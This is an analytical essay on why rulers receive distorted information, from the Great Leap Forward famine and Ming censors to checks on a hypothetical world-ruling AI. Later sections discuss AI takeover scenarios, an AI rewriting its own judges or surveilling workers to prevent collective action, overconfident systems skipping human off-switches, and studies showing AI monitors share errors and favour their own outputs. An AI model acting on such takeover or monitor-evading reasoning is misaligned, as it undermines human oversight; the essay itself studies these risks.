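*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast 1993) models why subordinates tell superiors what those superiors already believe. When a supervisor has no objective measure of workers' performance, he judges it by his own opinion, so workers gain by conforming to that opinion. This can happen even if the supervisor isn't vain, because the problem arises from the firm's need to give people a reason to work.

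A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this might affect an inspector. A ruler wants to know whether a province's harvest was good or poor, which are equally likely beforehand. His own impression from a short visit is right 70 per cent of the time. An inspector who spends a month in the villages is right 90 per cent of the time. The ruler cannot check the answer, so he pays the inspector a bonus of 10 if the report matches his own impression.

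| What the inspector does | Average bonus | How often his report is right |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses without leaving his office | 5 | 50% |
| Investigates and reports honestly | 6.6 | 90% |
| Repeats what he knows the ruler thinks | 10 | 70% |

If the inspector does not know what the ruler thinks, the bonus gives him a reason to investigate, because a month in the villages raises his chance of matching the ruler's view from 50 to 66 per cent. Once he knows the ruler's view, he can repeat it without leaving home and collect the full 10, and the ruler learns nothing beyond his own impression.

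Suppose the inspector visits the villages, finds a poor harvest, and knows the ruler believes it was good. He has about a 79 per cent chance of being right, but he loses the bonus if he reports what he found. If the truth comes out in only one case in ten, the reward for having been right would have to exceed 126, more than twelve times the bonus, to make an honest report worthwhile. It would have to be larger still if the ruler punished bad news.

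Paying inspectors a fixed salary removes their reason to agree with the ruler, but also their reason to spend a month gathering facts in the villages. Prendergast shows that firms may still do best to give up incentive pay so that subordinates report honestly. He also finds that subordinates' wish to conform is likely to make decisions more centralised, which in a dictatorship would make them depend even more on the ruler's own impressions.

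### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly. The party moved peasants into large communes and sent tens of millions of them to make steel or work in cities. Premier Zhou Enlai and the economic planner Chen Yun had earlier argued for a slower pace. Mao made both confess to mistakes, while the party removed cautious provincial leaders and promoted enthusiasts. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016, preliminary draft) describes how local officials responded by competing to announce record harvests.

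On 8 June 1958 a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat harvest of about 15 tonnes a hectare. By September officials in Guangdong were claiming some 450 tonnes of rice a hectare, more than sixty times what Chinese farmers harvest today. All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues give figures overstated their 1958 output to the central government. Jilin overstated its harvest least, by 13 per cent, while Sichuan reported double its real harvest and Shandong about four times.

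Mao and his colleagues knew that officials exaggerated, but they allowed for it far too little. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier for agriculture, made what he thought was a cautious estimate of 425 million tonnes of grain and guaranteed at least 375 million. The real harvest was about 200 million. Mao worried about how to use the supposed surplus and proposed resting some of the land, and the area under grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959.

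The central government had few independent ways to check these reports. It had closed the private grain markets, where rising prices would have signalled a shortage, and its newspapers were celebrating records. Local statistical bureaus depended on local governments. The head of the national bureau, Xue Muqiao, advised his provincial directors to report whatever pleased their leaders and to keep the real figures in case Beijing asked for them.

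In April 1959 the legislature also abolished the Ministry of Supervision, the state inspectorate, arguing that supervision worked only under the leadership of party committees. That left the party's own control commissions, which the committees already led. The ministry might have caught some false harvest reports, since these were errors in carrying out policy. But it still existed in 1958, when the most extravagant claims appeared, and it did not stop them.

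Three months later Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote to Mao during a party meeting at Lushan. He criticised the campaign's rashness and the false reports, though he did not mention famine. Mao circulated the letter, denounced Peng and replaced him as minister. The party then condemned more than three million people in a campaign against "right opportunism".

Mao had earlier made some of the same criticisms himself. *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), by the political scientist Thomas Bernstein, describes how in late autumn 1958 he condemned officials for working peasants to exhaustion without enough food or rest, which had led to epidemics, starvation and deaths. He recognised that officials did this because they feared looking like rightists, and he demanded that they solve these problems without giving up the Leap. After Lushan he revived the Leap alongside a harsher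 campaign against rightists, so in the autumn of 1959 an official could no longer safely repeat what Mao had said a year before.

Officials' hopes of promotion may have made matters worse. In 2011 the economists James Kung and Shuo Chen reported that provinces led by alternate members of the Central Committee, who could still hope for full membership, took more grain from peasants than provinces led by full members. But in an *Expression of Concern* (2023), the editors of the American Political Science Review warned that the article may contain errors that make its main findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. In *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014), Kung compared leaders ranked just above and just below the cutoff for full membership, and again found a difference in the grain they took. This design is better because such leaders were probably similar in other ways, but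 the result is not independent, since Kung co-wrote the 2011 article.

### What Mao knew

Estimates of the famine's death toll range from 16 million to 40 million. Fan and colleagues put it at about four million in 1959, ten million in 1960 and two million in 1961. They argue that the central government did not know how bad the famine was until the end of 1960, and they tested this by tracking two flows of grain. Beijing decided how much grain each province sent elsewhere. Provincial officials decided how much of the grain they collected to sell back to hungry villages, and from 1958 Beijing knew little about these sales.

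By 1959, provincial officials were already selling more grain back to places where the famine was worse. Beijing did not systematically take less grain from the worst-hit provinces until 1961. In 1959 it exported 4.16 million tonnes, more than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s. In 1960 it exported about 2.7 million tonnes while holding 16.5 million tonnes in its granaries. Fan and colleagues conclude that local officials knew about the famine and the central leaders did not.

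The figures would look the same if the leaders had known and had put cities, factories and exports first. In March 1959 Mao told a party meeting that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Historians disagree about whether he meant people or was using a figure of speech for industrial projects he wanted to cut. Some provincial officials reported shortages to Beijing in 1959. Beijing told them to find their own solutions, and a few months later they reported that all was well.

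Fan and colleagues reply that Mao depended on peasant support and reversed most of his policies once he understood what had happened. But his words in 1958 show that he already knew the Leap had killed people, even if he did not know how many. Marquis (2023), introducing an interview with a political scientist in *Martin Dimitrov on 'Dictatorship and Information'*, describes dictators as unable or unwilling to learn about discontent, and Mao seems to have been both.

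### Xinyang

In Xinyang, a prefecture of Henan with more than eight million people, several officials reported the truth. In June 1959 Li Ruiying, who headed the local women's federation, took a team to a model commune that was supposed to be growing 75 tonnes of rice a hectare. She found that the model was a fraud and that the peasants were starving, and asked Lu Xianwen, the prefecture's party secretary, for 105 tonnes of grain. He refused and labelled her a rightist. Her replacement also reported hunger, and the party labelled him a "vacillator". The replacement then tried to please Lu by holding a public meeting against peasants who hid grain, but it uncovered only rice husks under a thin layer of grain.

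Li's husband, Zhang Shufan, ran the prefecture's administration. He expected the 1959 harvest to be between 1.5 and 2 million tonnes, while eight of the nine members of the party's standing committee accepted a figure of 3.6 million. The real harvest was at most about 1.6 million. Zhang lost his post, and the province based its grain demands on the inflated estimate. When villages could not deliver, officials accused them of hoarding and beat people to death while searching for grain that did not exist. One commune secretary later said that he had set out three times to tell the county about the deaths but turned back each time, afraid that the county would label him a rightist.

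At least a million people died in Xinyang between October 1959 and April 1960. Local leaders covered up the deaths and stopped refugees from leaving. According to Fan and colleagues, Mao learned what had happened only on 24 October 1960. By most accounts he learned it from a report by a small team from the party's Central Control Commission and personnel department. So an inspectorate did tell Mao about the results of his own policy, but about a year after the mass deaths had begun. The CCP Sichuan Provincial Committee Supervisory Commission (1960) examined illness and deaths in Zizhong County even later, in a report dated 20 December.

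Soon after the Xinyang report, in early November, the leadership sent out an emergency letter that limited what communes could take from villagers and let families keep small private plots. Yet Mao blamed the disaster on sabotage. In a passage quoted by the South China Morning Post, he said "feudal forces" were wrecking socialism because the revolution was incomplete. The party removed Lu and purged many other local officials.

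In 1993, shortly before his death, Lu dictated a long defence of his conduct. He objected to the phrase "Xinyang incident" because people had starved in many places that spring. He had an obvious interest in spreading the blame, but he was right that the famine was widespread. Sichuan, Guizhou and Anhui were among the provinces with the highest death rates. Mao had blamed the way officials carried out his policy, though the policy itself was largely at fault.

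The conduct of local officials still mattered. In *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, Bramall (2011) used county data on deaths, harvests and weather to dispute the view that blame lies squarely with Mao and the party leadership. He agreed that the leadership's zealotry contributed significantly to the deaths and that the weather played only a minor part. Policy set impossible quotas, but officials had some choice about how brutally they enforced them.

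### When reports did change a policy

After the news from Xinyang, Mao sent other leaders to investigate the countryside. He also asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw, which suggests that he no longer trusted even his colleagues. Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, spent about two months in his home province of Hunan in 1961 and came back convinced that the harvest figures had been wildly wrong. Hu Qiaomu, one of Mao's secretaries, investigated the communal kitchens where villagers had to eat. Party documents collected by the Laogai Research Foundation include his reports, which the leadership circulated with Mao's comments. The party soon let villagers decide whether to keep the kitchens.

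The government raised grain imports from about 66,000 tonnes in 1960 to 5.81 million in 1961, took less grain from the peasants and sent millions of workers home. Deaths fell by about four-fifths in 1961, although villages kept less grain per person that year than in any other year of the crisis. Relief on this scale a year earlier would probably have saved millions of people.

Stalin had made a similar retreat in 1930, after forcing peasants into collective farms. His secret police recorded more than 13,000 peasant disturbances that year, peaking in March. On 2 March he published an article accusing local officials of being "dizzy with success" and of driving peasants into the farms against the party's wishes. Peasants then left, and the share of households in collective farms fell from over half to under a quarter by the summer.

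The Soviet police reported to Moscow through their own chain of command, and Mao chose his investigators himself, so neither ruler was relying on the officials who had caused the harm. Both men also had urgent reasons to listen, since Stalin faced revolts just before the spring sowing and Mao was running out of grain for the cities. It probably helped that they could blame subordinates, because a ruler who blames a policy's failure on how it was carried out can drop the policy without admitting that he was wrong.

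These corrections lasted only as long as the ruler wanted them. Stalin resumed collectivisation that autumn. Mao let Anhui province try contracts that set a harvest quota for each household, but stopped them in 1962 although they had helped to revive farming. Liu went further than Mao in admitting fault. He blamed 30 per cent of the disaster on nature and 70 per cent on people, according to O'Neill's *The politics of death*. Fan and colleagues link Mao's later decision to remove Liu in the Cultural Revolution to the criticism Mao faced in 1962 and his loss of influence to Liu.

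### Complaints that stop on the way up

The Chinese government now has far more sources of information than it had in 1959, including millions of complaints that citizens post online. But officials still decide which complaints their superiors see. Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, analysed leaked emails from one prefecture's propaganda department, whose job included monitoring online complaints and reporting them to the province. Between January and November 2014, the department listed 1,412 complaints as important and passed 590 of them on to the province.

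| Subject of the complaint | Complaints listed | Sent to the province | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing by the prefecture | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Wrongdoing in counties with ties to prefecture leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Wrongdoing in other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |
| Everything else, such as pollution or schools | about 1,010 | about 430 | about 43% |

A county had such ties if at least two of the prefecture's 14 top party leaders had been born or had worked there. After Pan and Chen accounted for other possible reasons for leaving complaints out, such as how many people the problem affected and whether the writer had direct experience of it, complaints against the prefecture were still 21 percentage points less likely to be reported upward. Complaints about problems that affected a group were also less likely to be reported than complaints from one person or household, and the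 most hostile complaints were less likely to be reported than milder ones.

The department mostly left complaints out rather than falsifying them, which is safer for officials because every report they send is true and omissions are hard to prove. Most of the complaints remained on public websites, but the province would have had to look for them. In 2016 the prefecture's party secretary was promoted to the province's top leadership.

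The study covers one prefecture and one channel, so provincial leaders may have heard about some of these cases in other ways. It also concerns wrongdoing by local officials, which national leaders say they want to hear about, so it does not show what happens to a complaint that a national policy is wrong. Officials have less personal reason to hide a complaint that does not accuse them, but passing it on could make them look disloyal.

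Other channels bypass local governments. *Dictatorship and Information* (Dimitrov 2023) describes how communist regimes in Eastern Europe and China built systems to collect news of discontent for insiders only. At first these mostly helped the police find opponents after they had acted. Later systems could detect frustration earlier, so regimes could respond with concessions, such as more consumer goods. China's state news agency reported on hunger and famine in a confidential bulletin, *Neibu cankao* ("Internal Reference"). Fan and colleagues therefore probably overstate how completely the leadership depended on provincial governments.

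Dimitrov's examples show that such systems could be accurate without saving the regime. East Germany's leaders had too little warning of the workers' protests of 1953, which spread to 14 of 15 provinces. By 1983 their secret police, the Stasi, correctly predicted that opposition groups would multiply around the environment, human rights and the arts, but could not prevent it. In Bulgaria, Todor Zhivkov knew in the summer of 1989 that other leaders were plotting against him, but he still lost power that November. A report that people are angry about food shortages may be evidence of a bad policy, but the ruler can respond by changing the policy or by arresting the people who complain.

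### A duty to criticise the emperor

Under China's Ming dynasty (1368–1644), some officials had a formal duty to criticise the ruler. The historian Charles Hucker described them in *The Censorial System of Ming China* (1966). The Censorate had about 110 investigating censors, who toured the provinces, checked records and could accuse officials far senior to themselves. They also had to tell the emperor when they thought he was wrong. A separate group, the supervising secretaries, could return imperial edicts for reconsideration.

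These officials had a reason to be honest that Prendergast's worker lacks. Educated men admired officials who told an emperor the truth, so a censor who lost his post, or even his life, could win a lasting reputation. The emperor could not take this reward away. The hope of such a reputation could also tempt critics to exaggerate, or to attack the emperor over minor matters.

Their most famous defeat came in a dispute over ritual. The Jiajing emperor had inherited the throne from a cousin in 1521. Senior officials insisted that he preserve the line of succession by treating his late uncle, a former emperor, as his father. He wanted to honour his own father instead. In the summer of 1524 more than 200 officials, censors among them, knelt wailing at a palace gate and refused to leave. The emperor had many of them arrested and about 180 beaten. At least sixteen died, and the emperor got his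 way on the ritual.

The officials had not told the emperor anything he didn't know, and it is debatable whether he was making a mistake. He disagreed with them, and they could not stop him. Exposing other people's misconduct to an emperor could be just as dangerous. In 1624 Yang Lian, a senior censor, accused the eunuch Wei Zhongxian of 24 crimes. The young Tianqi emperor trusted Wei, and Yang died in prison the following year.

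Another Ming official, Hai Rui, is said to have bought his own coffin before sending the Jiajing emperor a scathing criticism of his reign in the 1560s. The emperor imprisoned him, and he went free only after the emperor died. In April 1959 Mao urged party officials to learn from Hai Rui's courage, three months before he denounced Peng Dehuai for his letter. In response to Mao's call, Wu Han, a historian and deputy mayor of Beijing, wrote a play about Hai Rui's dismissal from office. In 1965 Mao's allies attacked the play as a veiled defence of Peng, one of the events that began the Cultural Revolution.

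## What carries over to checks that a single AI builds on itself?

Ming emperors could beat and imprison their critics, but they could not govern without officials. Other rulers depended on lenders, investors, soldiers or fellow commanders. Most of the checks that held against these rulers worked because one of these groups could hurt a ruler who broke the rules. An AI that controlled the world alone, a singleton in Bostrom's sense, might depend on nobody. Whether the history of dictatorships applies to its courts and inspectors depends on which of these pressures it would still face.

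### Colleagues and the fear of losing office

Chile's commanders could not make laws without one another's consent, and Pinochet had no good way to annul the 1988 vote once the others refused to join him. An AI that ruled alone would have no such colleagues. It could run thousands of copies of itself as ministers, generals and inspectors, but Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a reason to expect that the copies would behave differently from a dictator's lieutenants. In his example, 60 people in a group of 100 seize power and shut out the other 40. Nothing then stops 35 of the 60 from shutting out the remaining 25, so every member has to watch the rest. A group of identical programs with a common goal, which he calls a copy clan, does not have this problem. Myerson's captains desert a leader who cheats one of them because each wants his own pay, a motive that a copy caring only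 about the common goal would lack.

Copies of an AI might not stay identical. If one spent ten years running farms and another spent ten years running prisons, and each learned from its work, their judgements could diverge. An AI that allowed this would gradually gain something like colleagues, but it could also replace the copies with fresh ones every day.

A singleton need not be one mind, however. If five AIs with different aims jointly controlled all the world's weapons and could change their rules only by a vote, they would form a single decision-making agency, but any four could still stop the fifth. Such a council would have the same weaknesses as human ones. Before 1981, nothing restrained the Chilean junta when its members agreed, and Boix and Svolik expect power sharing to collapse when one partner becomes much stronger than the rest. That could happen quickly among AIs, since a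 member that doubled its computing power every year while the others added none would have 32 times as much after five years. The voting rules would also need to define a member, because an AI that enrolled four copies of itself would hold five of the nine votes.

Dictators who fear losing office have a reason to tolerate independent judges, who might protect them afterward. An AI that could defeat every threat to its rule would not need that protection. But Ginsburg and Moustafa expect secure rulers to give judges more autonomy, and Popova found that strong rulers could tolerate losing cases. A secure AI might let judges routinely overrule its local administrators, because their rulings could not endanger it. These courts would help it monitor its administrators, as China's administrative courts do for the party leadership.

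The fear would be real while the AI was still gaining power, because governments or rival AIs might be able to stop it. It would then have the same reason to offer them limits as the weak leaders in Meng's model. But Biya drove his predecessor into exile within a year of taking office, and Myerson admits that an established tyrant can escape the supporters who put him in power. A limit the AI accepted early on would survive its rise only if the limit left other people or AIs with power they could still use afterwards.

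### Soldiers, clerks and lenders

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove the need for human cooperation, which has limited every ruler so far. Rulers need people to carry rifles, collect taxes and keep power stations running, and these people can refuse. Pakistan's army did not protect Musharraf in 2008, and he resigned. If AI systems could do this work, a head of state, an army commander or the head of an AI company could seize and keep power with very few helpers. Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers: AI workforces that are loyal to one leader, secret loyalties in systems that everyone else believes are neutral, and a small group's exclusive access to the most capable AI.

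The argument about people who use AI to take power applies more strongly to an AI that rules by itself, since it would not need even the few helpers those people would. How soon it could do without people is less clear. An AI runs on chips, which depend on factories, mines and electricity. As long as human workers keep these going, they could stop work, but they would have to act together, and an AI that watched their messages could make that difficult. Workers would lose this leverage once machines could build and repair other machines.

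Rulers could also stop needing their subjects without a coup. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their citizens partly because they need citizens' labour, taxes and military service, and that a state that relied on AI instead would have less reason to listen to them. Regimes funded by oil are a milder example, since they can do without broad investment and so have less need for courts that investors trust.

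Outsiders gave rulers another reason to keep their word. English kings wanted loans, and Chinese officials gave foreign manufacturers fair judges because those firms could build their next factory in another country. Under a world government, firms would have no other country to move to. People could still refuse to invent things or to plant more than they need, so an AI that valued their work would have a reason to give them predictable rules. But Myerson's ruler protects only the people he needs, and people whose work an AI could do better would have nothing to bargain with.

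An AI might still keep its rules without any of these pressures if its makers had given it a lasting wish to keep them.

### Rules that could last for millions of years

Writers on the long-term future call this possibility lock-in. *What is lock-in?*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, collects definitions under which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel applied the idea to what Bostrom calls a singleton, writing that if a singleton run by a general-purpose AI has unchanging values, those values are locked in.

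Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022) describe in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* how an AI-run institution could keep its original purposes. Human institutions lose theirs because their founders die, new members read the rules differently, and neighbours conquer them. An AI could store a detailed digital account of its goals in many places and regularly compare the copies. For example, if each copy had a one in a thousand chance of a fault at a given point, and the faults were independent, a majority of five copies would be wrong there about once in 100 million cases. If nobody could tell how an old rule applied to a new case, the institution could restart a stored copy of the mind that wrote it and ask. It could also test new AIs against old ones before giving the new ones any authority. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution, with enough military strength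 to resist attack, could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

The argument depends on somebody first learning how to build AI that reliably pursues a chosen goal. Holden Karnofsky had made lock-in part of his case that this may be the most important century in history, but he later counted it among the weakest points of that case. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on his blog Cold Takes, he called his own main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and said it had no in-depth technical report to support it, only some informal notes by Riedel. The paper by Finnveden and colleagues filled some of that gap, but nobody has run an institution of this kind for even a year.

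In Chile, the rulings that constrained the junta came largely from judges who read the constitution more broadly than Ortúzar, its chief drafter, did. If the tribunal had been able to ask the drafters' stored minds what each clause meant, and had followed their answers, it would probably have constrained the junta less. This suggests that a rule that is always read as its author meant it protects the author's wishes, and so checks only people who want something else.

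An AI's rule can be stable without constraining the AI. If the AI can change the rule and does not, an observer can predict what it will do, but nothing stops it from changing the rule later. Hobbes made this objection to a king who binds himself, and Elster thought that a private resolution would give way. If the AI cannot change the rule, something else must be preventing it, such as a second AI or a machine it cannot alter. Whoever controls that obstacle shares power with the AI. If nobody controls it, the rule will hold even when everyone, including the AI, can see that the rule is wrong.

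Whether it is worth risking a permanent mistake depends on how good later generations would be at correcting one. Suppose, with invented figures, that founders have a 5 per cent chance of writing a seriously bad rule. If later generations can amend it, they have a 1 per cent chance per century of replacing a good rule with a bad one. If they also have a 10 per cent chance per century of repairing a bad rule, the rule will in the long run be bad about 9 per cent of the time, so making the founders' rule permanent looks safer. If their chance of repairing it is 25 per cent, the figure falls to about 4 per cent, and allowing amendment looks safer. Finnveden and colleagues make a good case that an AI could keep a rule, but not that later generations would be too poor at repairing rules for amendment to be safer. The founders would also have to choose without knowing what emergencies were coming,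 which is the overcommitment that worried Law.

### An AI that doubts itself

Dictators rarely set up checks to guard against their own errors. Exceptions include Antiochus III, who told his cities to ignore unlawful orders, and Mao, who asked his bodyguards to find out what was happening in their home villages, but only after millions had died. An AI could have a stronger reason to doubt itself. It could know that its makers might have given it goals slightly different from the ones they intended, or that a fault might have altered it.

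Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues (2017) used a simple model in *The Off-Switch Game* to show how doubt can make a check worth having even when nobody can enforce it. A robot that is unsure whether its plan is good for a person does better to let the person switch it off, provided the person judges well. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. If the robot goes ahead, the average result is 0. If it lets a reliable judge block bad plans, the average rises to 5. With a judge who misses one bad plan in ten, it is still 4.5.

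The benefit of asking a judge shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it thinks the plan has a 99 per cent chance of being good, acting alone is worth 9.8 and asking a perfect judge is worth 9.9, so it will stop asking if the delay reduces the value by 0.2. After Lushan, Mao set aside his earlier doubts about the Great Leap in the months when he most needed a check. Overconfidence could likewise lead an AI to set aside its doubts when it most needs a check.

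Such a check stops only what the AI would not have wanted if it had known better, so it does not constrain the AI as Chile's tribunal constrained the junta. It could still prevent enormous harm, but the calculation works only if the judge notices something the AI has missed. If the judge approved every plan the AI already favoured, the expected result would stay at 0.

### Inspectors copied from the AI they inspect

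In some ways an AI would make a better inspector than a person. A Chinese city's chief inspector knew that the party secretary had a say over his next job, and the commune secretary in Xinyang who turned back three times was afraid of being given a political label. An AI that nobody promotes or punishes has no such fears, unless its training rewarded it for agreeable reports, which would recreate the problem Prendergast described. If the inspecting AI also had no ambition, a singleton would not have to worry, as Brezhnev apparently did, that the head of the inspectorate might become a rival.

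A copy may, however, make the same mistakes as the original. The best evidence comes from language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions and can also judge other programs' answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports an experiment close to the case of a copied inspector. Researchers collected six models' wrong answers to questions about medical images and had models check them, without revealing which model had written each answer. A model was consistently more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even after the researchers allowed for some checkers being more lenient and some wrong answers being more convincing.

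Having the copy review work in a separate context may not help much. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the problems models found when reviewing the same material. It measured overlap as the number of findings two reviews shared, divided by the number that appeared in either. Reviews by one model in separate sessions overlapped by 52 to 62 per cent, and reviews by different models by 37 to 46 per cent. Giving the same model a different context and withholding the original request left the overlap at about 60 per cent. The researchers call this descriptive support rather than a test, since reviews that find different numbers of problems will also overlap less.

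Using a different model may not be enough either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models are by comparing their mistakes. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will often agree just because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Nine models judged 39 others on 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. One judge from the Qwen family rated a smaller Qwen model as right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model got 41 per cent right and the Llama model 51 per cent.

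More accurate models tend to resemble a good judge more, which explains part of the correlation, but a weaker correlation remained for every judge after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. They also had small models teach larger ones, and the larger models improved more when the two differed more. They then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The study does not establish why, although question difficulty explained little of the trend.

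*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if the models had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, it happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer in 99.87 per cent of the cases where both were wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others and would tempt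 any careful reader.

Newer studies measure how much these shared mistakes reduce the value of a panel. By a standard formula from survey statistics, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven families questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.391 on the main dataset, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

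Kohli's panel of nine judges was right 72.0 per cent of the time, while its best member alone was right 71.8 per cent of the time. If the judges had erred independently, the panel would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. The human annotators were equivalent to more independent judges than the panel was, between 4.0 and 5.8 depending on the dataset, but that comparison favours people because their own majority defined the right answer.

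The leading models of 2026 also make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three developers, on choosing the better of two responses. The models were right about 92 per cent of the time on average, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Their errors were also more strongly correlated than those of ten judges built from small open models. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic product labels for online shops, used 21 judges, many of them the same models with different instructions.

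| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Weaker inspectors can be worth having because they make different mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The three leading models voting by themselves were still slightly more accurate than the mixed panel, at 93.3 per cent against 91.5. On a second dataset, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel did better. Hossain and colleagues found that training models on preferences did not by itself account for the shared errors, so the cause is still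 unknown.

By this formula, any number of inspectors is worth at most 1 ÷ ρ independent ones. A thousand inspectors with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two, and a thousand copies that make identical errors are worth one. The stored copies that Finnveden and colleagues describe protect a rule against faults that affect one copy at a time, such as a damaged chip, but not against a flaw in the original.

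However, some evidence suggests that different models can make largely different errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested how well models checked long pieces of research and programming work against lists of requirements. The errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16.1 per cent in research and 20.6 per cent in programming. Some of this overlap may be chance, since the errors of two independent checkers who were each wrong a fifth of the time would overlap by 11 per cent. One model was especially strict about programming and often treated optional conditions as compulsory. Such work may give checkers more ways to be wrong than a multiple-choice question with one tempting wrong answer. The *SynthAVE* panel also outperformed each of its members, although it was equivalent to fewer than three independent judges.

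How a ruler combines inspectors' reports also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. An AI that followed only the majority of its inspectors would miss many correct answers from the minority. If it investigated whenever one inspector objected, it would catch far more errors, but it would also face many false alarms and need another way to tell who was right.

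These findings apply only partly to a world-controlling AI. Most come from test questions with known answers, and today's models learn from similar human writing. A far more capable AI might make few of these mistakes, or design its inspectors to differ from itself. The studies also don't measure whether models share aims, which matters more here. A copy could easily notice that a local administrator had taken twice the permitted levy, because that only requires comparing an action with a rule. It would be much less likely to notice that the levy was unjust if it had the same idea of justice as the AI that set it. Copied inspectors therefore look well suited to monitoring but poorly suited to finding errors in the AI's own policy, as was true of human inspectorates under Mao.

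### How far the comparison with states holds

Some writers think states are a good guide to AI. In *The Handover*, the political theorist David Runciman (2023) treats states and corporations as artificial agents that people built centuries before computers, drawing on Hobbes's description of the state as an artificial man. On this view, people have long lived under powerful decision-makers that are not human. In *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) used the record of dictatorships to ask how long a future world tyranny might last. He argued that dictatorships were weakest at the succession, because the heirs of Stalin and Mao relaxed their rule.

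Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in an essay on the website Arbital that corporations are poor models for superintelligent machines. On a problem that its employees cannot divide up, a company may do little better than its best employee, and it cannot redesign their minds. Bostrom's copy clan implies a similar objection about loyalty. A state consists of people who can disagree with its ruler, and most of the checks on dictators worked through such people.

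The comparison seems strongest while an AI still has rivals and needs human help, because its position would then roughly resemble a new dictator's. It is weaker once the AI is secure, since no ruler in the historical record was ever free of rivals, and weaker still where an AI can do things that no person can.

Because an AI can be copied, it need not die, and it would escape the succession struggles that Caplan counted on. Copying could also help a check. The AI, or the people under it, could store a copy of an AI judge and compare it with the working version years later to see whether anybody had tampered with it, which would be impossible with an Egyptian justice.

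People might also be able to inspect an AI's intentions directly and learn whether it means to keep a rule before it has the chance to break it. Barros, by contrast, needed a retired officer's transcripts to learn what Chile's commanders had wanted, and lenders to English kings could only guess whether a promise was sincere. Researchers can read the intentions of today's models only to a small extent, and an AI that controlled its own records might show them something false. Knowing an AI's intentions would also be of little use once nobody could act on that knowledge.

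An AI that can edit minds might also be able to rewrite its own goals so that it no longer wanted to break the rule. Ulysses, by contrast, needed ropes because he could not stop himself from wanting to follow the song. Bodin and Hobbes assumed a ruler whose will could change at any time, but the AI would change its will once and then leave it alone. It would not be constrained, since it would be doing what it wanted, but the people under its rule might be just as safe.

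The power that lets an AI build its own judges would also let it rewrite them. Mubarak needed a vacancy to bring the constitutional court under control, and Pinochet needed a comptroller to retire. An AI could instead edit a sitting judge so that it sincerely agreed with the AI. Life tenure and a fixed salary protect a judge's post, but they would not prevent this. The judge's software would have to stay out of the AI's reach, and somebody else would need enough power to keep it there.
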